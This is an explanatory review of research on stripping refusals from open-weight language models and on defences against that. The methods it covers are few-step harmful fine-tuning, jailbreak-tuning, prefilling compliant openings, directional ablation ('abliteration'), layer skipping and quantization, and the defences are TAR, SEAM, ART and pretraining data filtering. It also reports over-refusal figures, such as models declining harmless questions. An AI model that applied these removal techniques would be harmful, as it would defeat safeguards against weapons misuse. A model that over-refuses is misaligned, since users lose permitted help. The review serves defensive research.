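
*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of refusal training on base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The base version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a set of harmful requests. Training it to imitate refusals reduced this to 34.3%. Adding written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful reduced it to 6.7%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it to 1.2%.

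The base model may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) examined individual neurons that strongly affect refusals. Each neuron contributes one number to a model's calculations. In several base models, the same neurons already responded to harmful words such as "bomb". Refusal training seems to connect this existing recognition to refusing.

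Training a model to refuse largely leaves its knowledge in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural questions and found that safety training made most of them refuse sensitive questions more often, while the answers they still gave did not become less accurate. The study did not cover weapons or hacking, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that harmful knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove by training a model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around a model's underlying abilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that later training changes only a model's style, so that description may be too sweeping.

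### Why refusals are shallow

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

The researchers then had the base version of the model, which had received no refusal training, continue from refusal openings they supplied. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining usually continues to decline. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words. This seems to happen in practice, because the chat and base models differed most in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful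 answer and much less after that.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by the way training works. A word in a training example changes the weights more if the model gave it a low probability. Training pushes the correct word's score up with a strength of 0.99 if its probability was 0.01, but only 0.1 if its probability was already 0.9. A base model doesn't expect a refusal, so the first word produces a strong push, while the later words are easier to predict and produce weaker ones. They proved this effect for a model that becomes almost certain of the later words. Two real Llama models were much less certain, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

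A shallow refusal fails if the answer starts with something other than a refusal. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that assembles its text, so they can supply these tokens without changing any weights. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could redirect an answer even after a long refusal, so protecting only the opening would not be enough.

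Training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples suppressed unsafe words about three times as strongly as standard training did, including well into the answer. But someone who has the weights can still retrain the model.

### Losing refusals through fine-tuning

It takes few examples to fine-tune a model to answer harmful requests, because a refusal depends heavily on its opening words. The model mainly has to learn to start answering instead of declining, and the attacker doesn't have to teach it the answers.

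Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with matching answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests. This rose to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer.

Early experiments already needed little money or computing time to remove refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites one team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team used 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

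Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, though *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that it does so to a lesser extent. Shallow refusals are a likely reason for this weakening. The answers in ordinary training examples begin by helping the user, so training on them makes a helpful opening more likely in general, and the examples include no refusals of harmful requests to offset this. For example, a company that fine-tunes a phone model to summarise medical notes could weaken its refusals without meaning to, and should test them again before shipping the model.

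*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on harmful examples is more effective when those examples include a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. The researchers used the same wording when they tested the model. Their main targets were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune through an online service. Most experiments used 100 harmful examples, which made up 2% of the training data.

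Researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness, detail and persuasiveness. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 0.35. Adding an innocent instruction about writing style to the training examples raised the score to 0.7 or more, and the most effective jailbreaks raised it to 0.8 or more. The researchers don't fully know why these additions have such a large effect. The scoring didn't check whether the answers were correct.

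In further tests on two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, training on as few as 10 harmful examples could reportedly remove refusals almost entirely. Each run took about 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Adding jailbreaks made the most difference when training was limited. With enough harmful examples and training, fine-tuning without them worked just as well. A device's owner can train a copied model as much as they like, so they may gain little from adding jailbreaks.

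Murphy and colleagues conclude that when a company releases a model that others can fine-tune, it also releases the model's "evil twin", which is just as capable but will help with anything.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation, commonly called abliteration, removes refusals without any examples of harmful answers. It relies on how a model represents information as it runs. For each token, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, often several thousand long. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text.

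*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activations of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model, it identified one direction in the activations that strongly affected refusal. Removing this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Since these changes could turn refusals both off and on, the direction must help cause them.

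The geometry is easy to see with two numbers. Suppose a layer produces (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (0, 1). The amount of refusal in the layer's output is:

3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4

Removing it means subtracting four times the refusal direction:

(3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0)

The 3 is unchanged, so any information the layer stored there survives. In a real model, the refusal direction usually involves many of the numbers at once, but removing it works the same way. Because it is only one direction out of thousands, most of what the model represents stays intact.

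Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights so that the model no longer produced anything in the refusal direction. The computing cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The edit worked less well on some models when their standard instructions were in place. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its instructions and 79.9% without them. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 79.2% with instructions and 74.8% without. Someone who runs their own copy can delete the instructions, so the figures without them better indicate what an owner could achieve.

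In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, rather than a single one. They also found groups of directions, which they call cones, in which any mixture controls refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals across 11 sets of requests, including incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each set had its own direction, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

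*Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may answer a request even when it internally represents that request as harmful.

Although these findings show that refusal is more complicated than it first appeared, they don't show that it is harder to remove. Joad and colleagues suppressed most kinds of refusal by removing a single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets. Refusal directions may also help developers. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned model whose refusals have weakened.

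### Shrinking a model can weaken its refusals

Refusals can also weaken when a developer adapts a model for a small device. The developer may skip some of the model's layers to save power and memory. *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), an article from the University of California, Riverside, describes research there showing that the skipped layers can be essential for safety.

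*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) studied models that take both pictures and text. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model processes together with the user's words. The researchers skipped the encoder's later layers and left the language model intact. When they paired harmless pictures with harmful written requests, the models often answered requests that they refused when the encoder ran normally.

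The language model had learned to refuse while receiving numbers from one layer of the encoder. When it received numbers from an earlier layer, which were unlike those it had been trained on, it could still write a coherent answer but often failed to refuse.

To repair this, the researchers retrained the language model, rewarding safe answers while feeding it output from the encoder's earlier layers. They tested the repair on LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder has 24 layers. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 50.6% to 10.5% in one test, from 64.6% to 38.0% in another, and from 62.7% to 42.4% in a third. Average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, going from 48.7% to 48.2%.

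Those averages include versions too inaccurate for anyone to ship. When the encoder stopped within its first eight layers, the model answered only about 25% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 74% when it stopped within the last eight. For the more useful versions, the repair cut the share of harmful answers from about 50% to between 4% and 22%, depending on the test.

The study shows that developers should retest a model's refusals after removing layers. The researchers did not test skipping layers in the language model itself, or quantization, which is a more common way to fit a language model on a phone. They also did not test whether the repair, which is meant for developers who want to keep the refusals, withstands an owner who wants to remove them.

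### How common modified models have become

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has made. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, for terms such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories as of September 2025. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one popular open-weight model from Qwen. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 4 GB when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware.

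The number of distinct unguarded models is probably much smaller. The search also included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean someone removed a model's refusals, and many repositories hold converted copies of other people's models. One person can also download a model many times, so 43.1 million downloads doesn't mean 43.1 million users.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified models. Rates for the modified models ranged from 35 to 96%. In the clearest comparison, between versions of the same model, compliance rose after directional ablation from 4 to 67% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and from 12 to 82% for a 32-billion-parameter version. Some of the requests tested rules specific to China, so not all of this compliance would count as harmful elsewhere.

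In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by directional ablation, up from about 600 in 2024. Free software now automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it.

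The Financial Times and Alice tested such a tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, a journalist removed Llama 3.3's refusals in under ten minutes, and modified versions of both models then answered requests about biological or chemical weapons. Google replied that the problem was already known and affects every open model. Meta would not discuss the tests, but referred to its policy of not publicly releasing models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it has reduced that risk.

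Akerman says that the test needed only a standard laptop. This is more plausible for a phone-sized model than for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The tests were demonstrations without a measured success rate, but they show that removing refusals no longer requires a specialist. People can also skip the work by downloading a model that someone else has already modified.

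### What removal costs in general ability

Arditi and colleagues compared models before and after directional ablation on several standard tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table gives the scores before and after for the largest model from each family:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
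|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse, so removing refusals may also affect how a model handles these questions.

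Wollschläger and colleagues used the same method and found larger losses on TruthfulQA, of 3.0 to 8.3 points, across seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their own way of finding the direction reduced the loss by 40% on average. Careless editing can do more damage, and Sokhansanj found that modified models produced more errors and nonsense than unmodified ones.

Fine-tuning can also leave general ability mostly intact. In the jailbreak-tuning study, three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower.

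Tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, only approximate how useful a model is to someone planning harm. A model can keep its mathematics score and still give poor advice about a weapon. The evidence still supports the premise for ordinary models, because people can remove most refusals for a few dollars, usually with little loss of general ability.

### Why people remove refusals

People also remove refusals for legitimate reasons. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* includes fine-tuning software so that safety researchers can remove a model's safeguards and measure what the model could do without them.

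Another reason is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, but a model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces this to how similarly a model processes harmful requests and ones that only look harmful, so training it to refuse one kind makes it refuse more of the other.

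Nguyen and colleagues measured how often models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The base version of Llama 3.1 refused 6.0% of them, but after training to imitate refusals it refused 59.6%. Adding written reasoning to the training avoided this problem in a Gemma model, which refused only 0.8% of the questions while its rate of harmful answers fell from 72.1% to 7.9%. Llama trained the same way still refused 42.8%.

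More accurate refusals would not satisfy everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one of the automated removal tools, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

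## Training that resists modification

Because people can strip ordinary refusals from a model for a few dollars, several research groups have tried to train models whose guardrails survive changes to the weights, a property they call tamper resistance. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call a guardrail tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a safety test after a broad range of strong attacks on its weights. They assume an attacker who has all the weights but limited computing power, since someone with enough computing power to repeat a large share of the original training could train an unguarded model instead.

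Replacing a model's weights with random numbers would make it tamper-resistant but useless, so researchers have to measure what a model can still do as well as how safe it is.

Tamper resistance is also different from resistance to jailbreak prompts. Representation rerouting makes a model harder to jailbreak by disrupting how it processes harmful requests internally, but it did not protect an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from fine-tuning. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model in five different ways, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only ordinary refusal training.

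### TAR: practising against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance), which attacks the model over and over during training. It starts from a model that already has a guardrail and repeats these steps hundreds of times:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful material for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. Each step is one update to the weights, based on a small batch of examples.
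2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would do less damage, while keeping its ordinary abilities.
4. Discard the copy.

The training tries to make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ × average of *S*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. *S* measures how unsafe the attacked copy is, and *R* measures how much ability the original has lost on ordinary text. The two λs set the balance between safety and ability.

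Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the attacked copy takes a great deal of computation, because the effect passes through every step of the attack. As a shortcut, TAR calculates which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change directly to the original weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues built two versions. In one, *S* measures whether the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers. The other, their main focus, tries to keep the model from producing expert knowledge relevant to weapons. Its *S* rewards the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word of text containing that knowledge. An earlier method had tried to increase the attacker's errors directly, but the errors rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty kept them high throughout the simulated attack.

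The researchers tested this version on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended Llama 3 model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and after fine-tuning attacks it averaged 35.2%. Models protected by four other methods recovered to between 61.3% and 66.0%.

The refusal version helped much less. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

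### SEAM: making harmful fine-tuning backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method intended to make a model stop working properly when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples.

Fine-tuning relies on a gradient, a list showing how fast the model's error would rise if each weight increased. Each step moves the weights slightly against the gradient, which reduces the error. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful examples points the opposite way from the gradient for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else.

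Take a model with only two weights, and suppose the gradient for harmful examples is (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, fine-tuning changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). If the gradient for ordinary examples is (−2, −1), the error on them changes by about:

(−0.2 × −2) + (−0.1 × −1) = +0.5

The model has become worse at ordinary tasks. If both gradients had been (2, 1), the same step would have reduced the ordinary error by 0.5, and the attacker would have gained on both counts.

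SEAM's full objective has three parts:

*U* + α*P* + β cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ₒ)

The cosine similarity is −1 when the harmful gradient *g*ₕ and the ordinary gradient *g*ₒ are exactly opposed, so minimising it pushes them in opposite directions. *U* falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning to restore them, which does more damage to the model. *P* falls as the model gets better at refusing, and α and β set the balance between the terms. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks barely affected the model's general ability, so this term causes the self-destruction.

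Minimising the cosine exactly would require knowing how every weight affects the gradient for every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is a table with 49 billion billion entries. SEAM instead changes the weights slightly, recalculates the gradients and estimates the effect from the difference.

In one test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attacker used kinds of harmful content that SEAM had not trained on. The table gives a harmfulness score and the average score on four standard tests of ability, both out of 100:

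| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

The weakest attack did not make the SEAM model very harmful, and the strongest ruined it.

An attacker might try to avoid the damage by also training on ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues tested a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness reached 9.5 with SEAM and 76.6 without it, and ability was unaffected. They leave to future research attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, which a capable attacker would probably try.

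### Why the published claims shrank

Defence papers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers ran the tests, the best defence withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Steps and examples are different units, and 500 steps with 32 examples each would use 16,000 examples. But even measured in steps, the TAR defence withstood less fine-tuning in outside tests than its own paper claimed.

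TAR's designers at first reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the designers' own code to repeat three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. Originally, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's score.

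Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to standard software that ignored their data-shuffling settings, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they found that the protection held consistently for 500 steps but results varied at 1,000. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Random variation matters because an attacker can try again. If an attack works one time in five, a defender who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

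Averaging results across attacks can also hide a weakness. The original evaluation averaged 28 attacks, but 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA largely broke the defence, as the defence's designers had reported, but it hardly affected the average, even though an attacker would choose it.

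Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR resisted some attacks. Some failed because the first few training steps changed the weights so sharply that they damaged the model. Steadier training avoided the damage and recovered most of the knowledge. Even fine-tuning on harmless text that TAR was not supposed to affect recovered it, which suggests that the knowledge had been in the weights all along.

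The format of a test can also make its results misleading. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the usual test format, no better than guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. TAR's designers found that they had included biology texts in the training data by mistake, and a corrected version no longer had this weakness.

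### What a fair test needs

Qi and colleagues recommend that defenders say exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, then test it with attacks designed to beat that defence. The tests should vary the random order and the training settings, and the report should emphasise the worst result. They compare such specific claims to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

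A fair test also has to check that the attacked model still works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a shared test along these lines. It used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Two attacks fine-tuned a model on harmless examples, as a company might when adapting it to a task. Six used harmful examples, in some cases combined with jailbreaks or written in other languages. The ninth altered the model's internal values while it ran.

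For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and recorded the most harmful version that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to stay at 40.5% or above. Without this limit, some attacks would have counted as successful even though they left the model too weak to be useful. The version of one Qwen model that scored highest for harmfulness had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

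Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR reduced the worst-case score for Llama 3 from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

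Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Because poorly chosen settings could have weakened the defences, the researchers also tuned two of them to the models, but both still scored 0.82 or worse against a full-strength LoRA attack. TamperBench is strong evidence against the defences it covers, but it did not test SEAM.

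### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM both defend against fine-tuning, but directional ablation removes refusals by cancelling an internal direction, without any further training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, published in May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried it on models they had trained with each method. They also tried supplying the first words of a compliant answer. The table gives the attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests:

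| Defence | No attack | Opening words supplied | Directional ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the attack but gave it little protection from ablation. Its self-destruct mechanism depends on an attacker following the harmful gradient, and ablation doesn't use one. The SEAM model scored 63.0% on MMLU before ablation and 61.5% afterwards, so it did not self-destruct.

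These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work for someone who wanted a single modified model. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. The best single version chosen in advance answered 58% of the requests with SEAM and 6% with TAR.

TAR's large advantage over SEAM here may not be reliable. A separate experiment in the same paper, with the same model and requests, found an ablation success rate of 83% for TAR and 98% for SEAM. The TAR model in the main experiment was also much less capable, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, which may partly explain why it gave fewer harmful answers.

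The separate experiment also included fine-tuning, the attack that SEAM was designed for. Fine-tuned models answered 73.4% of harmful requests with SEAM and 76.6% without it. These figures don't measure general ability, so SEAM could still have damaged the model as intended. However, the 73.4% rate is far above the near-zero harmfulness in SEAM's original tests.

Models small enough to run on phones were also vulnerable. With SEAM, ablation succeeded on 38% of requests for a 1-billion-parameter model and 41% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Adding the opening words raised these rates to 61% and 80%.

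Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to ablation. At each training step, it finds the layer where removing the refusal direction would do the most harm, simulates the removal, and adjusts the original model so that the edited version is less likely to produce harmful answers.

The researchers report a gain of 10 to 20% from adding ART to existing defences. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, for example, adding ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Used alone, ART reduced the rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ART made no difference to fine-tuning attacks unless the researchers combined it with TAR, and even then ablation succeeded on 67% of requests.

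### What these defences cost ordinary users

Training a model to resist modification can make it worse for ordinary users. Qi and colleagues asked the corrected TAR model harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it often produced gibberish. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. TAR's designers had measured a smaller loss, averaging 10.6 points on academic questions, because they tested a narrower range of tasks.

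A developer can accept less tamper resistance to preserve more of a model's general ability. When Tamirisa and colleagues cut the weight on tamper resistance in TAR's objective to a quarter, the model's score on academic questions rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, but its biology score after attacks also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

SEAM appears to reduce a model's general ability less. Its designers measured an average drop of less than one point, although Kuo and colleagues found a five-point drop on MMLU with a newer model.

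Many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them for harmless purposes, and a defence that prevented this would remove much of a model's value. TAR and SEAM both allowed harmless fine-tuning in their designers' tests. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% without restoring the restricted biology knowledge. A SEAM model kept its abilities after training on 2,000 harmless requests that sounded sensitive.

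But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if a user's data contains any of the restricted material, the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. A hospital that fine-tuned a biology-restricted model on notes about infectious diseases might damage the model without knowing why.

### The case for slowing attackers down

Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance raises the initial cost of an attack, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other measures. Delaying an attacker is still useful, just as a safe that delays a burglar for 15 minutes is useful partly because the alarm may bring someone in that time. Tamirisa and colleagues also give a legal reason for using tamper resistance. American tort law expects developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and releasing a model that anyone can easily turn to harmful uses may fall short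 of that.

However, nobody is likely to interrupt a person who is modifying a model at home, and the person can make as many attempts as they like. People who download a copy that someone else has modified also avoid the extra work that resistant training creates. That work may be small anyway, since Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much of one.

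Tamper resistance seems more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work isn't trying to defeat the guardrails, so it won't keep changing the training settings until they fail. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, tuned to this attack, reduced the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. The benefit was smaller on other models, but this is a realistic level of protection for a business that fine-tunes on data it hasn't fully checked.

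Defences might make attacks much harder still if developers built them in earlier. TAR and SEAM modify a finished model that has already learned the dangerous material. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) instead intervened during pretraining, removing medical texts from the training data and regularly training the model to become worse at predicting such texts. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge to a 1-billion-parameter model as after filtering alone.

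## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model may fail to answer a question about a dangerous virus because its developer trained it to refuse or because it never learned the answer. Someone who only types questions can easily confuse the two cases. Directional ablation removes refusals, so both kinds of model then try to help, but only a model that learned the answer can give it. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls measures that developers take before training "uniquely durable".

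Developers have tried three ways to produce a model without dangerous knowledge. They can filter dangerous texts out of the pretraining data, remove the knowledge from a finished model through unlearning, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in a part of the network they can delete before release.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning is usually the cheapest of these because it starts from an existing model. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting dangerous text. Another, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model to shift its internal values in a random direction when it processes dangerous text and to keep them unchanged for other text.

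Hazardous knowledge often comes back after unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Another attack removed certain directions from the model's internal values without changing its weights. This raised its score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, slightly above the 64.4% it scored before unlearning, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that models learn to suppress the knowledge instead of losing it.

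Quantization can also undo unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to preserve the model's other abilities, and coarse rounding can erase these changes. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54. With an 8-bit step of 0.02, the file stores 25 before unlearning and 27 after. A 4-bit step is about 16 times as large, or 0.32, so the file stores 2 in both cases. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantized model is nearly the same as one that never went through unlearning.

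*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit quantization recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. *KUDA* (2026), however, describes an unlearning method whose effects lasted at both 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. A developer should therefore test unlearning on the quantized model that users will receive.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data works better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

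The filter had two stages to limit the computation needed. First, a program searched every document for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, then checked the rest to identify which ones to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre graphics processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

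The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the term search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Even the classifier discarded a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that at a setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents the classifier flagged were hazardous.

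The researchers also had to improve the test, because a model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model rated each possible answer separately and could not compare them. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although circuit breaking, another name for representation rerouting, lowered those scores further. Filtering did not appear to lower overall scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology.

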